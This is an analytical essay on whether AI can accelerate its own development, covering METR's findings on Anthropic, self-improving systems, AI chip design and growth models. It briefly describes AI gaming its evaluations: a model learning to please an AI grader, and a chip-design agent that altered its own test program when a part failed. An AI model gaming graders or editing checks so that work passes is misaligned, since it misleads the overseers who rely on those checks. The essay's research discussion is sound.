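METR's November report is the best evidence on this question. For the report, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 staff interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

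METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this number is very uncertain.

Anthropic's own published estimates had been below a doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to thezvi, and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

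The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

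Staff gave much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were right, the company could still be moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take

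0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time. Making AI infinitely fast at its share would bring the total down only to 0.45. To go much faster, the company would have to hand over more of the remaining work or find a way to do without it.

At the time of METR's report, AI contributed mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

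### Programs that improve programs

In some narrower systems, AI already runs the whole cycle of proposing a change, testing it and keeping it. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. It works like this:

1. People supply a working program and a second program that scores it.
2. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes to the code.
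3. The computer runs each changed version and scores it automatically.
4. The system stores promising versions, and the model draws on them in the next round.

A person who wanted faster delivery routes could supply a simple route planner and a program that scores each planner by adding up the kilometres in its routes. AlphaEvolve could then try thousands of planners without anyone reading them.

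Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, the family of language models that proposes AlphaEvolve's changes. It made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AI therefore sped up the production of AI, but only slightly. It would take about 70 separate gains of that size to halve the training time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang and colleagues, edits its own code. It starts with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent edits a copy of its own harness, the software around the model. The edited agent then attempts tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench (bug reports from real software projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The archive keeps older agents as new ones join, so a later round can start from an older agent if the newest ones stop improving.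 Over these rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 31% on Polyglot.

The agents got better at programming, and because editing an agent is programming, the gains could help with later edits. But the language model inside them stayed the same. People had also chosen the benchmarks and written the rules for picking agents from the archive, and the agents couldn't change either. People had similarly decided in advance what counted as an improvement for AlphaEvolve.

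### Who decides that a change is better?

An evaluator is whatever decides that one version is better than another, such as a test, a mathematical proof checker, another AI or a person. Mingguang Chen and colleagues classified 1,250 papers for their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that the quality of the evaluator limited every kind of self-improvement they looked at.

One ranking orders evaluators by how far they can be trusted. Formal verifiers come first, since a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and a model's unaided opinion of its own work comes last. Systems have improved themselves most convincingly with evaluators near the top of the ranking, which is why there has been so much success in mathematics and programming. For example, a computer can test a sorting program by running it and checking that the resulting list is in order.

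Chen and colleagues cite an influential result by Huang and colleagues that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In another study cited by Chen and colleagues, nine models revised translations of literary works. The revisions made the translations more fluent, but improved their faithfulness to the original meaning less consistently. A model that judged its revisions by fluency could keep revising and rate each new version as better while errors of meaning remained.

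Training on such judgements can make the problem worse, because a model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Suppose the laboratory with the contract problem uses an AI to grade summaries, and the grader gives longer ones higher scores. Training could produce a model that writes longer summaries without getting any better at interpreting contracts. If the next grader is built from that model, it may also score longer summaries higher.

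Most of the surveyed systems use an automatic signal to measure improvement, while people audit the results. Few also rewrite their own criteria for improvement. The survey can't cover unpublished work inside the leading companies, which probably have the most advanced systems.

A better evaluator could automate more of the research. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could train agents against an AI reviewer's scores if the reviewer could reliably recognise good research. Their reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but every draft was bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good paper.

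Chen and colleagues treat choosing what to work on as a separate problem from evaluating the results. Even a perfect evaluator could measure only whether a laboratory's model had become better at reading contracts, not whether contracts were worth working on.

### When might AI build its successor alone?

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people would still supervise it.

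METR's report made some people expect automated AI research sooner. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Todd's dates depend on the last part of the work being about as easy to automate as the part AI has just taken over. That seems doubtful, because companies hand over the easiest tasks first. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it covers tasks that AI does with a supervisor, and doing even the first of them without one would be a different achievement.

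Forecasters have also been too cautious recently. According to thezvi, forecaster Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic bases its expectations partly on the length of tasks that models can complete. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and Anthropic says it has been doubling roughly every four months. Another year at that rate would bring it to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks.

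Anthropic also describes a future in which the trend stalls, though it considers this unlikely. AI's research judgement might not improve with more training, or chips and electricity might run short. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

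## Could AI make better hardware for itself?

AI agents can now design a small processor with almost no human help, but people still run every factory that could make it. People also lead the design of the much larger processors used to train today's leading AI models.

The answer therefore depends on whether "better hardware" means better designs, better chips, or many more chips. A design is only a computer file, but somebody has to manufacture better chips, which do more calculation for the same money or electricity. Having many more chips eventually takes more factories and power plants. An AI could be very good at producing designs and still be unable to build a factory.

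### From a specification to a running chip

A new AI chip goes through roughly seven stages:

1. Circuit design is intellectual work. Engineers decide what the chip should do, describe its circuits in code and simulate them to find mistakes. AI agents now write some of this code.
2. Layout is also intellectual. Engineers use design software to work out where every component and wire goes. Ordinary programs did most of the detailed placement long before today's AI.
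3. Making the masks is mostly physical. Masks are patterned plates that work rather like stencils for printing circuits onto silicon. Machines draw the patterns, and people run the machines.
4. Fabrication is physical. A chip factory, or fab, builds up the circuits in many layers on a disc of silicon, which takes months. Machines do the printing and etching, while people install, adjust and repair them.
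5. Packaging is physical. Workers and machines cut the disc into chips, test them and connect them to memory.
6. Installation is physical. Builders put up a data centre, and technicians fit the chips into it with wiring and cooling.
7. Supplying power is physical. Construction crews build power plants and lines, and operators keep them running.

Even the physical stages depend on a lot of research. For example, engineers at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC work out how to make smaller circuits, and the Dutch company ASML designs the machines that print them.

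An AI that took over only the first two stages would still save a lot of time. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. It estimates that designing the most advanced type it lists costs $600–650 million, with human labour making up roughly 50–70% of that. Sequoia has invested in a company that wants to automate this work, so it has a reason to stress the expense. On its figures, the design would still cost $180–325 million if AI did all the labour for free.

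Mistakes are also harder to fix in hardware than in software. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) says that a fault can, in the worst case, force a "re-spin", which means new masks and another round of manufacturing. Programmers can often fix a bug in a training program the afternoon they find it.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google has used AI to help design its AI chips since 2020. Its program AlphaChip helps lay out the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the processor on which Google trains and runs its Gemini models. AI therefore helps with at least one stage of designing the hardware for later AI.

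AlphaChip decides where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this to a game. The program starts with a blank grid, places one component at a time, and receives a score for the finished layout. Training adjusts its neural network to make high-scoring layouts more likely. AlphaChip first practises on parts of older TPUs.

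The score combines wire length, how densely the components are packed and how crowded the routes between them are. It stands in for the measures engineers care about, such as the finished chip's speed and power use, which take much longer to calculate.

Google DeepMind says AlphaChip takes hours to produce chip layouts that are as good as or better than those people make in weeks or months. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. It also describes a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the AlphaChip project, and the comparison isn't public.

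Outside tests have been much less favourable. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaChip with human layouts, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In the team's first study, it did better than AlphaChip.

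Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because the critics had not let the program practise on other chips first. Goldie and colleagues consider this practice the program's main advantage, and compare skipping it to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They said the critics had also used only 26 processes to collect practice attempts, compared with Google's 512, stopped training too early and used designs for older manufacturing technology.

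This complaint was reasonable, and the critics repeated their tests. For their 2025 revision, they started from a trained AlphaChip that Google had released, ran 256 data-collecting processes, doubled the recommended training and added designs for newer technology. Annealing beat this AlphaChip in seven of nine comparisons on wire length and in six on Google's own score, but AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of timing. Human experts beat AlphaChip on most measures for the larger designs. For one processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and a commercial tool from the company Cadence fewer than three.

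Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had worked at Google, also published a critique accusing the AlphaChip team of questionable research practices, which the team denies. Goldie and colleagues point out that he now works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated and in 2024 added an addendum without retracting anything. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Markov answered that "none of the major concerns" had been addressed and that nobody could reproduce the results without Google's private data.

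Some of the disagreement comes from the two sides testing different things. The critics ran Google's public program on public designs, while Google's best evidence comes from TPU parts that outsiders can't see. Repeated use in TPUs is good evidence that the layouts are good enough for an expensive product, but not that they are better than the best alternative. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims. Another critic, Madden, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public tests itself, which would settle much of the dispute.

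An AI, like any automated designer, could keep raising a layout's stand-in score without making a better chip. Cheng and colleagues found that the score only weakly predicted the quality of the finished layout, though Goldie and colleagues called an earlier version of that analysis flawed. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still describes the relationship between such early measures and a chip's final speed, power and size as an open problem.

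### Agents that design whole processors

AlphaChip handles one part of the layout stage. Newer systems use language models as agents to attempt the whole design process, from a written description to a layout file ready to send to a factory.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor. After 12 hours without human help, it had produced several complete versions that met their speed target in the design tools. The team rates the result as roughly equal to a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. The agent reasoned poorly about timing and a chip's overall structure, and it needed very precise instructions. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* described a newer version that spent 80 hours designing a circuit for running AI models.

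*ChipOmni* (2026) describes a larger design that an agent took from a written specification to a finished layout with no human help after the start. When one part of the chip kept giving the wrong signals, the agent changed the test program and the processor's logic. Checking software found no violations of the manufacturing rules and no mismatch between the circuit and the layout.

That design contains about 224,000 standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits. This is probably a few million transistors, while a leading AI processor has more than 100 billion. Passing the checks also doesn't guarantee that a manufactured chip will work.

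In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person still set the goals, proposed directions such as letting the processor run several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. AI agents did the detailed design and tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. These tests give agents real measurements without waiting for a factory, but an FPGA is too slow and small to stand in for a leading AI processor.

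*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 353 chip-layout tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the concepts than at carrying out the work with real software. The successful agents may do better partly because people built them for the job and gave them many chances to run checks and correct mistakes.

Investors expect rapid progress. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It had launched publicly less than two months earlier. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes the company's aim of automating the work that begins once engineers finish the specification, structure and circuit code. Ricursive had no commercial chip or public test results at the time of the investment, according to CIOL's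 *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*.

ChipAgents, which builds agents that design and check chips, had raised about $134 million by July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design*). Two similar firms received smaller investments (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*; Metinko, 2026, *Agentrys raises $24.5M for agentic chip design*). These investments are evidence of what investors believe about AI chip design, but weak evidence of how well it works.

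### Three feedback loops

If AI became as good as human engineers at all of this work, how much faster would AI improve? The research organisation Forethought tries to answer this in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which distinguishes three ways better AI could lead to better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods, as AlphaEvolve did when it made Gemini's training slightly faster. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

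| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months, to update factories and print new chips | About 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy available on Earth |

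The delays vary within each loop. Developers can improve a model after its main training much faster than they can train a new one. A factory can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but if ASML invents a better printing machine, somebody has to build and install it first. Forethought expects AI to shorten some of these delays as it improves.

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. For software, Forethought cites an estimate that doubling the intellectual effort gives about 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last. If the amount of AI labour has also doubled, that work takes about 11% less time, so progress accelerates. At 0.4, even with twice the labour, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, so progress slows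 sharply.

The historical record looks better for chip technology. Forethought calculates that each doubling of all hardware research has led to about five doublings in computation per dollar. That research included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so Forethought expects fewer doublings from intellectual work alone. It expects a further fall as chips approach physical limits, but still thinks more than one doubling is likely.

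The argument is simpler for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, or more than twice as many if the robots have also improved. This works only if the robots can build everything they need and raw materials don't become much harder to get.

Forethought raises its estimate to about 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and about 90% if all three do. These numbers are the authors' judgements, which Forethought calls very rough. It also assumes that AI already does all the work in a loop, and sets aside regulation and conflict. The 80% for chip production is therefore the chance that progress would accelerate if robots took over chip factories and people did not hold it back, not the chance that robots will take over the factories.

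The room for improvement is measured in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. For example, a training method that gets the same result with half the calculation doubles effective compute. The software figure of one trillion is based on the assumptions that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much calculation to train as a person needs to learn, and that software could then become another ten million times more efficient. This figure is particularly uncertain, and Forethought's own summary gives it as ten trillion.

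The hardware estimates have a firmer basis in physics. Forethought thinks today's kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold. The rest of the millionfold improvement would require new technology that uses close to the minimum energy physics allows for ordinary computation.

### The example of Intel

Chips have helped design better chips for decades, and this has not caused an intelligence explosion. In 2010, Ramez Naam, a software engineer whom Vinding quotes, gave the example of Intel, which used its own processors in the computers that designed the next ones. Faster processors allowed more detailed simulations and let design software take over more of the work, which helped Intel make even faster processors. But many hundreds of people worked on each design, and Intel's growth as a company gradually slowed.

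Naam concludes that feedback loops can exist without causing runaway growth, because other forces eventually slow them down. That seems right, although a company's growth isn't a very good measure here, because Intel can run out of new customers while its processors keep getting faster.

One reply is that people were always the slow part of the process. Faster computers sped up the calculations at Intel, but its engineers thought no faster than before. If human-level AI replaced the engineers, faster computers would speed up their part of the work too, so we can't infer from Intel's history how fast AI could improve hardware without people.

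Vinding doubts that people are the main constraint. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy production would soon become the limit, and that improving those means improving much of the economy. Chip design partly supports both sides. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and another nine to manufacture, package and install. If AI cut the design time to one month, the whole process would take 10 months instead of 33, making it more than three times as fast, but designing the chip instantly would save only one more month.

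### Factories without people

To make its own hardware without human labour, AI would need robots that could mine and refine materials, and build and run chip factories, data centres and power plants. It would also need robots that could make and repair other robots. If any of these jobs still needed people, human labour could become the bottleneck.

Chip factories are already highly automated. Machines carry silicon discs from one step to the next and do nearly all the processing. The remaining human jobs are harder to automate because they are less predictable. For example, a technician may have to find an unfamiliar fault inside a machine, and a construction worker may have to fit pipes in an unfinished building.

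Robots in 2026 were far from doing all of this. Companies were trying humanoid robots in factories and warehouses, mostly on repetitive jobs such as moving parts and boxes, but none had a robot workforce that could build a chip factory. In 2025, Forethought described robotics as a relatively slow area of AI, and it expects AI to automate chip production last of the three loops. Better AI might speed up robotics, but companies would still have to manufacture the robots in large numbers.

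The supply of parts and electricity also limits what a better design can achieve. AI processors need fast memory beside them, and memory chips were scarce in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so many. Only a few companies make the most advanced kind, and a new factory takes years to build. Electricity was short too, and a finished data centre can't use its chips until it has enough power. An AI could help by designing chips that need less memory or power for the same work, but any extra power plants would still have to be built.

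The equipment and skills are also spread across the world. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as countries outside the United States that are important to the chip industry. An AI company that automated all its own research would still depend on factories and suppliers that it didn't own.

None of this sets a permanent limit on speed. Forethought points out that fruit flies, each with its own brain, can double their numbers in days, so physical things that compute can multiply very quickly. But, as Forethought acknowledges, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, so general-purpose chips may take longer to make.

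### Better designs, better chips and more chips

Human-level AI could probably produce better chip designs without human labour. The work happens on computers, and AI agents have already completed small designs by themselves. Leading AI processors are far larger, so the biggest uncertainty is whether automatic tests can distinguish good designs from ones that merely score well. If they can't, engineers will still have to judge the results.

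People would have to turn those designs into better chips, at least with the factories of 2026. The AI might not need anything unusual from them, since TSMC already manufactures designs that other companies send it. Improvements that depend on new materials or chip-printing machines would be slower, because somebody has to run physical tests. AI could therefore speed up hardware progress a great deal, but that progress would still depend on people.

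Chip production is the furthest from AI's control. AI can help plan factories and find faults in them, but building them without people would require robots that don't exist yet. In one scenario, Forethought expects all three loops to produce extremely fast progress eventually, but delays keep the early pace close to that of 2020–2024.

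## Would AI keep improving if people stopped investing?

AI companies have added researchers, chips and money every year while their models improved. If they kept their current staff and computers but added no more, their software would probably keep improving, but more slowly each year. This applies at least to AI as capable as it was in late 2026. If the companies stopped all spending, progress would end when their computers lost power.

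Human-level AI might change this, because it could do research that companies now have to hire people to do. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. This requires AI to add to the research effort faster than the research gets harder.

### Why progress has needed more of everything

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion usually argue something like this:

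1. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work.
2. AI has kept improving only because companies kept adding researchers, chips and money.
3. Nobody can go on adding them at that rate.
4. So progress will slow down, even if AI does part of the work.

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling chip density about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. They found similar declines everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms.

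Chips kept improving for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. The evidence from chips suggests that in an industry with a fixed number of researchers, progress would slow but not stop.

An eighteenfold rise over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, and AI companies have expanded much faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for AI. The total staff of the leading companies grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The compute used to train a notable model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

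Genewein and colleagues separate recent growth in effective compute into three rough yearly factors. Chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms get the same result with a third of the computation. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which they round down to ten. If companies held their spending steady, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3).

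That is too optimistic as a forecast, because growing numbers of researchers and experiments helped produce the better chips and algorithms. On a fixed budget, the 1.5 and the 3 would probably fall too.

Existing AI would still get much cheaper for a while. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall fourfold a year, which they consider conservative, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would need about $250,000 in six years. But this only lowers the price of the same work, and getting a better AI takes more research.

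### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder. It comes from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency. It doubles when an AI of the same quality needs half as much compute.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At 0.6 they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
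- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At 0, a fixed team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about 29% unless more researchers join.
- δ (delta) is a constant that fits the equation to the actual speed of research.

The left-hand side is the absolute amount of improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β. This rate rises with more labour but falls as software improves, because the easy ideas have already been found.

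Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Here are two cases, both with λ at 0.6. The last row assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

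| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed to keep growth steady after a doubling | 1.8 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| Labour that AI supplies after a doubling | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | About 7% higher | About 13% lower |
| Time for ten doublings | About 3.7 years | About 10 years |

At a constant growth rate, ten doublings would take five years. Either way, the software would end up about a thousand times as efficient, with no extra chips or people. AI could therefore improve a great deal by itself even if the sceptic is right that it won't set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

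Taken literally, the accelerating case would bring infinitely many doublings within about seven and a half years. That can't happen, so the equation must fail at some point before then. No program will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top expert, as Davidson and Houlden (2025) note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

### Estimating the strength of the loop

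Nobody knows the values of λ and β for AI research. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the balance between them from past progress, and they explain in their paper how they reached the figure of 1.2 that Forethought uses for its software loop. A figure above 1 means that progress accelerates.

They started with image-recognition programs, which have the best data, and then made five adjustments:

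| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows a more capable model | 2.8 |
| Work done after the main training, such as fine-tuning, adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer find easy gains by moving to bigger machines | 1.7 |
| Research will have become harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

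The adjustments nearly triple the estimate, then bring it below its starting value. Most of them are judgement calls, and a slightly larger final reduction would have put the result below 1. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. This figure comes almost entirely from their range of 0.4 to 3.6, about 58% of which lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

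A loop that started at 1.2 wouldn't accelerate for long either. Davidson and Houlden assume that the number falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. They guess that those limits are between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first AI that can do all AI research. If the limit is ten billion times, the number drops below 1 and progress starts to slow once software has become about 46 times as efficient.

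If people stopped investing, AI could still make several years of progress in one, because handing the research over to AI would itself cause a jump in speed. If AI replaced each human researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast, there would be 900 times as much research labour. In one economic model, this makes software progress only about 15 times as fast, because adding labour has diminishing returns. A more cautious estimate from the same analysis is 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32.

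They estimate a 60% chance that software alone would deliver more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would deliver more than ten years' worth. They assume that the company buys no more chips, that its existing chips keep running, and that nobody pauses the work to check it. They warn against trusting the exact numbers.

### Would the researchers run out of chips?

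The condition that λ must exceed β leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden's main model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so if the compute for experiments stays fixed, progress accelerates only if half of λ is greater than β. In the accelerating case in the first table, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Half of λ is then 0.3, which is less than β, so each doubling would lower the growth rate by about 13% instead of raising it by 7%.

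With the same λ, their estimate of 1.2 would hold only if β were about 0.25, meaning that research gets harder much more slowly than in either case in that table. Each doubling would then take only about 3% less time than the one before. The earlier figure of 11% for Forethought's software loop was higher because it was based on the assumption that doubling labour doubles useful work.

Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

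Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies that could easily switch between the two should have shifted heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu measured the shift with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually caps useful research effort.

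Their first estimate was 2.58, which supports the case for an acceleration. Because bigger models may need bigger experiments, they then replaced a company's total computation with the number of nearly full-sized experiments it could run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding large experiments.

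The results conflict because each unit of computation got cheaper while a full-sized experiment got more expensive. Under the pessimistic result, progress with a fixed amount of compute could accelerate only if research got easier as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define their categories differently, but −0.10 depends heavily on the ratio of research compute to training compute, and nobody has measured how that ratio changed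 over the decade.

Researchers' guesses are less pessimistic. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the compute would make them only 40% slower. But they were imagining their existing team with fewer chips, which is different from adding hundreds of times more researchers without adding chips.

A freeze on compute might also make some good ideas of little use. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many ideas help only in bigger models, a company that can't build one gains little from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap. Researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because they expected to have larger models soon. With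 fixed compute, they would have a reason to look for different ideas, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

The one direct comparison of AI and human labour on this kind of problem comes from METR, which had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the humans' returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, but they are what one would expect if agents find the easy improvements quickly and are bad at finding the rest.

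### Would it run out of things to learn from?

A model also needs data, and people disagree about how much must come from the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the dispute, with Tom Davidson on the optimistic side.

In mathematics and programming, AI can generate problems, check its own answers and train on the ones that pass. Davidson thinks AI researchers would also soon find much more efficient ways to learn. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more, so better methods must be possible. An AI with such a method might need only a little real-world data to confirm that it works.

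Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, an AI-policy research centre, replies that much of the data for AI research doesn't exist yet. People know how to run a huge computing cluster, or which experiments are worth trying, without having written it down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

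Reed's argument seems stronger for chip factories than for software. AI companies already have their code, experimental results and transcripts of their agents' work, whereas a technician's intuition about a faulty machine goes almost entirely unrecorded. He also expects the shortage to make an intelligence explosion take years longer, which is a weaker claim than saying the shortage would prevent one.

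A freeze on spending would affect data as well as chips. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on data from outside suppliers has risen to billions of dollars a year. Some of that money pays for simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds them, says that progress depends on scarce human experts and warns that companies that rush will just produce "slop."

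### The 15% test

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI had already reached self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

1. How much software efficiency grows when research effort grows. They use 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
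2. How much the index rises when software becomes more efficient. They use 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
3. How much research effort rises when the index goes up by one point. Almost no data exist on this.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1, so the third quantity has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

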